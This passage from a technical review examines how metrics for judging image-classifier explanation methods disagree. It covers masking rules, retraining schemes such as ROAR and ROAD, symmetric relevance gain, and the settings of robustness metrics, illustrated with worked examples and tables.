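| LRP | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.53 / 0.99 |
| Occlusion | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.45 |

DeepLIFT ranks last on average sensitivity and first on the Lipschitz estimate in all three datasets. An evaluator who used only one of these metrics could call it either the least or the most robust method, depending on which one they chose.

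The Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity are each fairly consistent, so unreliable measurement does not explain their disagreement well. When Klotz and colleagues ran Hedström and colleagues' reliability test on ten metrics, the Lipschitz estimate had the highest reliability, at 0.79 out of 1, and average sensitivity was joint second at 0.68.

Taking a mean instead of a maximum is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because average sensitivity and max-sensitivity agreed closely on photographs. Differences in noise or in how the attributions were scaled are more likely causes. Klein and colleagues adjusted the metric settings for each dataset where the default scores failed to separate the methods, while Klotz and colleagues used the Quantus toolkit's defaults.

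The random map's high score on average sensitivity is a clearer warning, because the map beat all five real methods on two datasets even though its values have nothing to do with the input. Klotz and colleagues suggest that averaging over enough values makes uniform noise look relatively stable. In Stassin and colleagues' experiments, the same metric correctly ranked random noise poorly.

### Faithfulness metrics: the weakest agreement

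Stassin and colleagues compared six faithfulness metrics and found no pair that correlated significantly on all models and datasets. Faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate, which works in a similar way, correlated on ImageNet (tau of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for VGG-16) but not significantly on CIFAR-10. Pixel flipping and Selectivity, a version that removes patches instead of individual pixels, correlated significantly on CIFAR-10 (tau of 0.79) but did not agree consistently on ImageNet.

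Settings and noise are more likely to explain these results than the idea that each metric measures a separate, stable aspect of faithfulness. If each metric did, closely related metrics should keep roughly the same relationship when the dataset changes.

Stassin and colleagues tested how the values used to replace removed pixels affect each metric's rankings. Using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they kept the explanations fixed and replaced removed pixels with black, white, random values between 0 and 1, or uniform values between the minimum and maximum of the image or patch. Selectivity's rankings were stable across the four masking rules, with every tau above 0.85. For the other metrics, every tau was below 0.9, and some were below 0.2 for pixel flipping and for Arya's monotonicity metric, which measures how steadily the model's confidence rises as features are added in order of importance.

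A tau below 0.2 means that more than 40% of the pairs changed order when only the replacement colour changed. The masking rule also affected how closely the metrics appeared to agree. The correlation between pixel flipping and Arya's monotonicity was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with uniform ones. A published correlation between two faithfulness metrics therefore may not hold when their settings change. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several masking rules whenever comparing explanation methods on faithfulness.

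Klein and colleagues' results show that a single method's rank can vary widely between metrics. On photographs, Occlusion ranked second of 17 on faithfulness correlation, third on region perturbation, and 16th on pixel flipping. Region perturbation and pixel flipping both remove the highest-ranked parts of the image first, but Klein and colleagues replaced those parts with uniform noise for region perturbation and with black for pixel flipping. They also used different region sizes for the two metrics.

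They also tested whether metrics of the same property ranked a method more similarly than chance would. On images, averaged over faithfulness, robustness and complexity, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, DeepLIFT, Score-CAM and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. They did so in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and two other methods based on SHAP. One of those two, Kernel SHAP, ranked near the bottom on most faithfulness and robustness metrics, so metrics can also agree by ranking a method low.

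Klotz and colleagues compared two faithfulness metrics on three satellite image datasets, and the metrics ranked the same explanation method first on only one. The faithfulness estimate ranked Grad-CAM first on BigEarthNet and Occlusion first on the other two. IROF, which removes whole segments of the image, ranked DeepLIFT first on BigEarthNet, then Occlusion and Grad-CAM on the other two. They also varied IROF's settings on BigEarthNet. Its reliability was 0.75 when they removed the least important segments first and filled them with the mean colour. When they removed the most important segments first, it was 0.64 with the mean colour as the fill, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise.

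### Why agreement was stronger on documents

Saifullah and colleagues' *DocXEval* is the main exception. Five faithfulness metrics in the paper correlated strongly with one another: faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate, sufficiency and two metrics based on removal curves. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

Some of this agreement may be real. Saifullah and colleagues removed whole words and image patches, which are more meaningful units than single pixels. They also tested several ways to replace the masked features, separately for text, position, layout and images. They tried each replacement on 10% to 80% of the features and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so an unusually large drop probably means that the replacement confused the model.

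But the metrics also share much of their calculation. One removal-curve metric uses the curve for removing the most important features first, and the other measures the area between that curve and the one for removing the least important first. Sufficiency starts with everything masked and adds features back from most to least important, which produces the same partly masked inputs as removing the least important first, in reverse order. Three of the five metrics therefore depend on two curves, so some correlation between them is inevitable.

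All five metrics also use the same masking rules as the explanation methods that need masking, which favours certain methods. Feature Ablation, for example, defines a feature's importance as the drop in output when that feature is replaced, and the faithfulness estimate measures how well importance correlates with the same kind of drop. Feature Ablation and Occlusion scored far ahead of the other methods on this metric. Saifullah and colleagues did not rerun the comparison with a different masking rule, so the high correlations are good evidence that the ranking is stable under one family of settings, but weaker evidence that Occlusion is the most faithful method.

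### Metrics that cannot separate explanations

Two faithfulness metrics in *DocXEval* did not correlate with any of the others because their scores carried little information. Saifullah and colleagues used a version of monotonicity that gives a score of 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are added, and 0 otherwise. Almost every explanation scored 0, since one small fluctuation at any step is enough to cause it. Stassin and colleagues had already encountered this problem and replaced the yes-or-no result with a percentage.

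The other metric was infidelity, which Saifullah and colleagues computed by adding noise to the input. Its raw scores were almost identical for all methods except two based on attention. On both metrics, all or nearly all of the 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable. Software can still rank the methods from 1 to 13 by such scores, but the order means very little.

Uninformative metrics can also appear to agree. Klein and colleagues' results for 3D medical scans may be an example. Faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and a monotonicity metric produced identical rankings of all 17 methods, but those rankings largely follow the order in which the paper lists the methods. LIME, listed second, ranks third, and the next five methods rank fourth to eighth in the same order as the list. Sorting tied scores by list position could produce this pattern, in which case the perfect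 correlation would be an artefact.

Localisation metrics have a similar weakness in satellite images. If one type of land covers the whole scene, every pixel lies inside the marked region and every map gets a perfect score. Of the ten metrics that Klotz and colleagues tested, the two localisation metrics had the lowest reliability, at 0.52 and 0.51.

### Agreement on averages and on single images

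Most of these correlations compare scores averaged over many images. Tomsett and colleagues separated this from the question of whether a metric gives consistent results for individual explanations. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. When alpha is low, average scores may be a poor guide to which method will score best on the next image.

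Tomsett and colleagues found that metrics could be statistically unreliable, so two metrics could give the same average ranking but different rankings for most individual images.

### What the control maps reveal

When two metrics disagree, correlations cannot show which one is wrong, but control maps sometimes can. Stassin and colleagues worked out how each family of metrics should rank their three control maps, then compared the expected rankings with the actual ones.

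The broad Gaussian blob ranked poorly on the complexity metrics, as expected. It ranked best on max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, as it should, because the map never changes. But the Sobel filter ranked among the best methods on the Lipschitz estimate, even though its edges shift when the input changes. Stassin and colleagues therefore prefer either sensitivity metric to the Lipschitz estimate.

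The two randomisation metrics correctly ranked the Sobel filter and the blob poorly, but random noise did well on them. Klotz and colleagues found the same weakness in the random logit test, which checks whether explanations for two different classes differ. Random noise scored 0.96 to 0.98 on this test, ahead of every real method on all three datasets. Random noise had no such advantage on their version of the parameter randomisation test, which measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the model's weights are random.

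Faithfulness metrics produced the most troubling results, as none of the six consistently ranked all three controls low across the models and datasets. Pixel flipping and Selectivity gave random noise a good rank with ResNet-50, even though Selectivity had been the most stable metric when the masking rule changed. Arya's monotonicity ranked the Gaussian blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

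A good rank for the blob can be justified, because the classifier may well rely on evidence in the centre of a photograph, but a good rank for random noise cannot. This failure does not always occur. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, both faithfulness metrics ranked random noise below all five real methods on every dataset.

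## How does the masking rule change a faithfulness ranking?

The masking rule can reverse a faithfulness ranking even when the model is simple. Suppose a bank scores applicants with f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the account balance, both in thousands. An applicant with x = (3, 1) scores 5. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the score by 3 for income and by 2 for the balance, so income matters more. But if the average applicant has an income of 2 and is overdrawn by 1, replacing each feature with its average lowers the score by 1 for income and by 4 for the balance, so the balance matters more.

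The deletion score reverses too. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Explanation | Replace with zero | Replace with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks income first | **2.25** | 3.25 |
| Ranks the balance first | 2.75 | **1.75** |

Neither calculation is wrong. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by:

drop = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

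Masking with zeros compares the applicant with someone who has no income and an empty account, which shows where the applicant's 5 points come from. Masking with averages shows why this applicant does better than most, because it compares them with a typical applicant, who scores 0.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, the best explanation depends on the masking rule. When the evaluator replaces features with zeros, methods that rank features by weight times value, such as Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, get the best deletion score. If the evaluator instead adds random noise to a feature, the feature's value cancels out and only the weights determine the best order. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient then gets the best score. But their noise is always positive, so adding it to a feature with a positive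 weight raises the output, and the best order is the reverse of the gradient's.

Images have no obvious equivalent of an empty account, and in medical scans the absence of something can itself be a symptom. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried replacing pixels with the image's mean, with the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and with the average of healthy scans at the same position. The healthy average at least helps show how a scan differs from a normal one, which a doctor might want to know. The results still varied with the replacement value, and the paper found no clear criterion for choosing a reliable one.

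### The choices in a removal test

The most obvious choice in a masking rule is what replaces the masked pixels. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50. Their 11 masking rules included noise, constant colours, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, and rules that keep part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one rule to another. Stassin and colleagues had found the same when they compared four rules.

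The effect of removal order depends on the replacement value. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranks three explanation methods under two masking rules. One rule fills the gap with content from a random training image, and the other fills it with plausible content that a diffusion model generates.

| Masking rule | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
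|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
| Random training image | Least important | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks best in two configurations and worst in the other two. Changing either setting alone changes the ranking, but changing both leaves it the same. An evaluator who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that the ranking was stable.

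The size and shape of the removed pieces matter because scattered holes disrupt an image more than a single hole of the same area. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked ImageNet photographs one pixel at a time. At first, masking random pixels lowered a VGG-16 network's confidence faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this pixel-flipping result would mean that a random ranking is more faithful than Grad-CAM's. Like random masking, the methods that did best, including the plain gradient, pick out isolated pixels, while Grad-CAM highlights connected regions.

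To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, Wang and Wang masked a random selection of pixels from a large set of Grad-CAM's top pixels. This lowered confidence more than either purely random masking or ordinary Grad-CAM masking. Grad-CAM had therefore found a region that mattered, but it scored lower because its pixels were next to each other. The separation is only approximate, since scattering the masked pixels also changes which pixels the evaluator masks.

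The share of the image removed can also change what a test measures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports different results when only the top 10% or 20% of pixels are kept than when results are averaged over every share. Keeping a small share tests whether a compact set of pixels is enough for the prediction. Over the full range, most methods eventually recover the original prediction, and keeping more pixels after that no longer separates them. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that evaluators without a true explanation cannot know how much of the input it should cover, so no share is correct in general.

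Finally, an evaluator can use the model as it is or retrain it on masked images. Retraining is meant to solve one problem with masking, but it introduces another.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Blacking out parts of a photograph can lower a model's confidence either because it removes evidence or because it makes the image look strange, and the deletion curve doesn't distinguish between these causes. Zheng and colleagues found that removal tests sometimes scored random explanations higher than explanations that matched the known answer.

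In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). The evaluator removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, low accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information about the class. ROAR requires a new model for every explanation method and every share of pixels removed. It also evaluates a different model from the one being explained. If a photograph contains two equally good clues and the original model uses only one, the new model can learn the other.

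### How a mask can reveal the class

The shape of the mask can reveal the class even after the relevant pixels are removed. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task where a model must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained model can infer the side from the position of the hole. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the explanation gets a bad ROAR score.

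Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking. There are two ways to add up the information that x′ and M together carry about C, starting with either the mask or the image:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

The vertical bar means "given". Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives Rong and colleagues' identity:

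I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape. I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who had already seen the masked image. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator because it offsets the leak. If the removed pixels are all the same grey, anyone can read the mask directly from the image, so the mitigator is zero.

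Suppose both sides are equally common in the left-right task, so the class carries 1 bit of information, and a perfect explanation removes the whole object. The remaining pixels carry 0 bits about the class. With a grey fill, the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for the retrained model to reach 100% accuracy. With the same pixels removed and a fill that hides the hole completely, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the model can only guess, with 50% accuracy.

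High accuracy counts against an explanation when the evaluator removes the most important pixels first, and in its favour when the least important go first. Leakage raises accuracy in both orders, so an explanation whose masks reveal the class will score too badly in the first and too well in the second.

### ROAD: hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues' solution is to make the removed pixels hard to detect. Their masking rule, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

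x = (1/6)(sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12)(sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because they are closer. If the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the direct neighbours contribute 0.3 and the diagonal ones 0.2, so the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel gives one equation, and a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise then prevents a network from detecting the exact linear pattern.

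The researchers ran their tests on CIFAR-10 with eight explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that drops negative signals on the way back through the network), and three versions of each that combine explanations of noisy copies of the image. To measure how much class information the masks leak, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A small network could also identify pixels filled with a constant colour almost perfectly, but it made many more mistakes when the pixels were filled by noisy linear imputation.

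The table gives the Spearman correlations between rankings of the eight methods.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

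When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the two removal orders gave essentially unrelated rankings. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one smoothed by averaging over noisy copies ranked last when pixels were removed from most to least important, and first when the order was reversed. Leakage should produce this pattern, and this method's masks were also the ones that gave almost 80% accuracy. With noisy linear imputation, the method ranked first in both orders.

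Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step and called the new method ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

Leakage explains the results without retraining less well. A model that has never trained on masked images cannot have learned what the holes mean, yet its two rankings disagreed just as much under a constant colour. The improvement from 0.01 to 0.58 is probably due more to the images looking less unnatural. Both orders also use the same fill, so its faults could affect both rankings.

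ROAD is still used to check older metrics. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports it alongside insertion and deletion because of the leakage problem. The results are averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.003, so the random part of ROAD's fill hardly matters. A different masking rule might still change the result.

### How much can the model still recognise?

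Blücher and colleagues measure how harsh a masking rule is before they use it to judge any explanation. They remove pieces of the image in random order, track the probability of the originally predicted class, and take the area under the curve:

R = average of AUC(π) over random orders π

They call R the reference out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. A high score means that the model still recognises the original class when much of the image is masked. They take this as a sign that the masked images are reliable inputs.

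Tracking the original class matters because the model's highest class probability can stay high even after its prediction changes. For example, if an evaluator fills the gaps in a photograph of a dog with pieces of a duck, the model may assign a high probability to "duck" while the probability of "dog" falls.

They varied four choices and summarised how far each one moved R:

| Choice | Typical variation in R-OMS |
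|---|---|
| Replacement content | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

The replacement content affects harshness the most, but the other choices can also matter. Blücher and colleagues checked which choices best predicted whether a setup would give the most common ranking. The number of superpixels, which are groups of pixels that the evaluator removes together, predicted this at least as well as the replacement content did.

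The effect of a fill also depends on the size and number of superpixels. Constant colours are less disruptive with a few large superpixels, while generated fills are more convincing with many small ones. The model matters too, as two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture responded differently to a constant colour. One was trained with a more elaborate procedure that altered its training images, and it remained confident about heavily masked photographs that the standard version no longer recognised. An evaluator therefore cannot judge a masking rule by how natural the result looks to a person, or assume that a rule suited to one model suits another.

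### Symmetric relevance gain

R also explains why the two removal orders are informative under different masking rules. Let MIF be the area under the curve when the most influential features go first, where lower is better, and LIF the area when the least influential go first, where higher is better. (One equation in the paper swaps these labels, but its diagram and later formulas use them this way.) The improvement over random removal is:

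most relevance gain = R − MIF

least relevance gain = LIF − R

Areas lie between 0 and 1. Under a harsh rule with R = 0.2, an explanation can gain at most 0.2 by removing important features first, because the model's confidence collapses whatever the evaluator removes. It can gain up to 0.8 in the other order. Under a gentle rule with R = 0.8, the limits are the other way round. Adding the two gains cancels R:

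SRG = LIF − MIF

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the difference between the two areas. If an explanation has areas of 0.45 and 0.05 under a harsh masking rule and 0.90 and 0.50 under a gentle one, its SRG is 0.40 under both.

Blücher and colleagues tested SRG on 40 configurations, combining five kinds of replacement content, four superpixel counts and two ResNet50 models. In each, they ranked six explanation methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs. The configurations produced 17 different rankings when the most influential features were removed first, 23 when the least influential were removed first, and seven with SRG. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across configurations was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided gains.

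SRG can only cancel a shift that affects both curves equally. In the bank example, the winner still changes because the two masking rules measure different things. The explanation that ranks income first has an SRG of 2.75 − 2.25 = 0.5 with zeros and 1.75 − 3.25 = −1.5 with averages, while the other explanation has the same scores with opposite signs.

Picard and colleagues report a similar failure on real images. They computed SRG for 12 explanation methods under ten masking rules and found that the ranking still depended on the rule. They say their result differs from Blücher and colleagues' because the earlier tests lacked rules that remove a lot of information. This seems only partly convincing, because those tests included filling gaps with random training images, which was already very harsh by the R-OMS score. Picard and colleagues also compared more methods, so more pairs could switch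 order (66 instead of 21).

### Can a masking rule be both thorough and natural?

A good masking rule should remove the evidence and leave an image that the model can process normally. Picard and colleagues used the fall in the network's raw class scores to measure how much information each rule removed. To measure how unnatural the masked image was, they used its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Among the existing rules they tested, those that removed more information also produced more unnatural images.

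This trade-off helps explain why insertion gives more stable rankings than deletion on their ResNet50. Insertion starts from a fully masked image, and about 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. Its stability may therefore mostly reflect how quickly each explanation's ordering restores an image similar to the model's training data.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a metric that fills the gaps with an image-generating model. This seems to avoid the problem, but a good generator can put the removed evidence back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generator paints in more snow. The prediction hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

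The husky example also shows a weakness in R-OMS. Diffusion fills had the highest R-OMS scores in Blücher and colleagues' experiments, but we cannot tell from the score whether this was because the images were realistic or because the fills had restored some of the evidence.

Picard and colleagues instead make a masking image for each model. They adjust an image until the features entering the network's last layer are close to zero, then use its pixels to fill the masked areas. This rule balanced their two measures better than the other rules did. This advantage is partly built in, because both measures depend on the network's response, which the method optimises directly. They acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image.

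### Training on masks that ignore the explanation

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) adapt the model to masking by continuing its training with one randomly positioned patch blanked out in half of the images. The position does not depend on the image or the explanation, so the mask reveals nothing about the class and I(C; M) is zero. The same model can then be used to evaluate all explanation methods, whereas ROAR needs a new one for each.

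Their metric, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), divides an image into patches, usually 16. The evaluator deletes one patch at a time and records the drop in the raw score of the target class. The metric is the Spearman correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, averaged over N images:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r(attribution per patch, output drop per patch)

The extra training worked as intended. A ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%, but its accuracy after deleting the patch whose removal did the most damage rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Unfamiliarity with blank patches had therefore caused part of the original drop.

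Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods changed very little when they varied the masking rule or the number of patches. The ranking with blank patches had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for blur. The correlation was 0.93 between the rankings for 4 and 16 patches, and 0.90 between those for 16 and 64. They also trained the model with each masking rule they tested, so the result supports the procedure as a whole but does not show that an unmodified model would give the same ranking under all three rules.

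This stability comes with limitations. Deleting one patch at a time misses backup evidence, as in the earlier example of the bird's beak and wings. A score based on 16 patches also cannot show whether the attributions within each patch are right. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which makes them hard to distinguish. The metric also evaluates explanations of the adapted model rather than the original, although Hesse and colleagues found that the adapted model's predictions were much closer to the original's than a different architecture's were.

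F-Fidelity extends the idea to larger deletions. Zheng and colleagues train the model on random masks covering up to a share β of the input, then never remove more than that share during the test. Instead of deleting everything an explanation highlights, they delete a random part of it:

α = min(α₀, βD / s)

Here D is the number of features, s is the number highlighted, α₀ is the share of highlighted features the evaluator wants to remove, and α is the share actually removed. With 1,000 features, 400 of them highlighted, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the evaluator removes 100 features instead of 200. This keeps the test images close to those the model was trained on, but adds two settings, α₀ and β.

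### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, 2025) defend retraining but argue that ROAR removes the wrong pixels. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, which leaves those with negative attributions in place. Suppose stripes count towards "tiger" but more strongly towards "zebra", so they have a negative attribution in photographs of tigers. ROAR leaves the stripes on the tigers but removes them from the zebras, where they are the main evidence. Stripes now appear only on tigers, so the retrained model can identify tigers even more reliably than before.

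Cai and colleagues tested three gradient methods on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods scored worse than random under ROAR on every dataset. When they instead kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining meant a better explanation, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets. Retraining only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, gave the same ranking about 100 times faster.

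Cai and colleagues take this result as support for their approach, because they expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds. But they also filled the removed pixels with the reference value that Integrated Gradients uses. They argue that an attribution calculated relative to a reference makes sense only with that reference, and that changing the fill would bias the test. Their choice is reasonable for checking whether Integrated Gradients works as intended, but less fair for comparing it with methods that have no reference value.

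Blücher and colleagues' results suggest how much it can matter whether the explanation and the metric use the same masking rule. They computed Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, and scored them with SRG. The score was 0.47 with the same rule and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. LRP scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked above it with or without a match. Matching also does not guarantee a good score, since Integrated Gradients did no better than random in Cai and colleagues' own tests on the SwinT transformer.

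### Fix the rule or vary it?

The best argument for fixing the metric is that some disagreement is only error. If a grey fill reveals the class, including it in an average makes the average worse. ROAD, SRG and IDSDS each reduce a specific distortion. A shared standard would also make papers comparable and stop authors from choosing the rule that suits their own method.

It is hard to decide which metric to fix. Wang and Wang note that nobody has shown in theory that any replacement value is free of information. The improved metrics also contradict one another. The table shows whether averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, improved Integrated Gradients.

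| Test | Data | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD | CIFAR-10 | Better |
| SRG | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Worse (0.12 against 0.23) |
| IDSDS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Worse |
| Keeping the top pixels and retraining the last layer | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Better |

The papers may have smoothed differently, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the explanations. But three of the tests used the same dataset and architecture, and anyone who adopted one of them as the standard would have reported a clear answer.

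Some disagreement is also worth keeping. Rong and colleagues removed much of the inconsistency between removal orders, but they remark that "perfect agreement might not even be desirable", because one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* likewise attributes the differences between its ROAD results to the properties each setting emphasises. In the bank example, an evaluator who forced the two masking rules to agree would lose the distinction between an applicant's total score and their advantage over the average applicant.

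The case for varying the rule therefore seems stronger, if the evaluator first excludes rules with known faults, such as a fill that reveals the class to a retrained model. Recent papers already do some of this. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses the difference between insertion and deletion, which has the same form as SRG, and adds ROAD as a further check. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose the mean colour as its main masking rule before the final evaluation on 1,000 images, then repeated the evaluation with blur on the same explanations. Choosing the main rule in advance keeps the final results from influencing that choice. But a mean colour and a strong blur both leave smooth patches, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement with a rule that fills the gaps with texture.

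## How do perturbation size and neighbourhood change robustness and other scores?

Robustness metrics change the whole input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes, whereas a masking test replaces part of the input completely. Users of robustness metrics therefore have to choose how large a change counts as slight. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide shows six settings for max-sensitivity: the number of nearby inputs, a bound on the noise, the type of noise, a function for comparing two explanations, and two formulas for length that determine how the toolkit scales the result. The guide advises users to vary the settings that affect a metric most, and the toolkit counts each combination as a separate metric.

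### Searching a neighbourhood

A neighbourhood contains too many inputs to test them all. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced max-sensitivity and estimated it from 50 random inputs, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. That paper also used a radius of 0.1 but searched for the worst neighbour, choosing each new input to test from the results so far. On one photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost identical image that lowered the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

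The search used up to 200 evaluations per input, but only up to 40 for LIME and SHAP, because they are slow. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst case, which makes a method look more robust than it is. LIME and SHAP still scored as less stable than the gradient-based methods, so the shorter search probably understated the difference.

Random sampling gets worse at finding the maximum as the number of features grows. Suppose an attribution depends on the sum of all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Raising every value by r changes the sum by 150,528r. Adding independent uniform noise between -r and r to each value typically changes it by only about 224r, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. So on large images, a sampled maximum can be much closer to the typical effect of noise than to the worst case. Average sensitivity doesn't have this bias, because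 extra samples make an average more precise without pushing it upwards, but it can hide a rare, large change.

The size of a neighbourhood depends on the distance measure as well as the radius. If each of an image's 150,528 values may change by up to 0.1, the whole image can move a straight-line distance of up to 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8. An evaluator who treated 0.1 as the straight-line limit would search a far smaller neighbourhood. The effect of a given radius also depends on the scale of the input. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) add noise to the original pixel values before rescaling them for the network, so that the noise is measured on the original pixel scale.

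### Two settings that interact

The model f(x) = max(0, x) returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One explanation of its output is the gradient, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Another is the input times the gradient, which is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. At x = 0.1, the two explanations are 1 and 0.1.

At radius 0.05, every neighbour lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The gradient never changes, while input times gradient changes by up to 0.05. At radius 0.2, the neighbours range from −0.1 to 0.3. The gradient changes by 1 when x falls below zero, while input times gradient changes by at most 0.2. The larger radius therefore reverses the robustness ranking of the two methods.

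However, the original gradient explanation was ten times as large as the other one. Dividing each change by the size of the original explanation gives 0 for the gradient and 0.5 for the other explanation at the smaller radius, and 1 and 2 at the larger one. The gradient now has the smaller change at both radii. The table also includes the Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs.

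| Score (lower is better) | Gradient, r = 0.05 | Input × gradient, r = 0.05 | Gradient, r = 0.2 | Input × gradient, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | **0** | 0.05 | 1 | **0.2** |
| Largest change, divided by original size | **0** | 0.5 | **1** | 2 |
| Lipschitz estimate | **0** | 1 | 10 | **1** |
| Lipschitz estimate, divided by original size | **0** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an evaluator starts at radius 0.05 with the division, then varies one setting at a time. Increasing the radius or removing the division alone leaves the gradient ahead. The order reverses only when both settings change, so this evaluator would wrongly conclude that neither setting affects the ranking.

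The number of samples can also change which method ranks first. At radius 0.12, one twelfth of the neighbourhood lies below zero. Ten random samples all miss that part in 42% of runs, and the gradient then ranks first because its largest change is 0. In the other 58%, its largest change is 1 and it ranks lower. With 50 samples, the chance of missing that part falls to about 1%.

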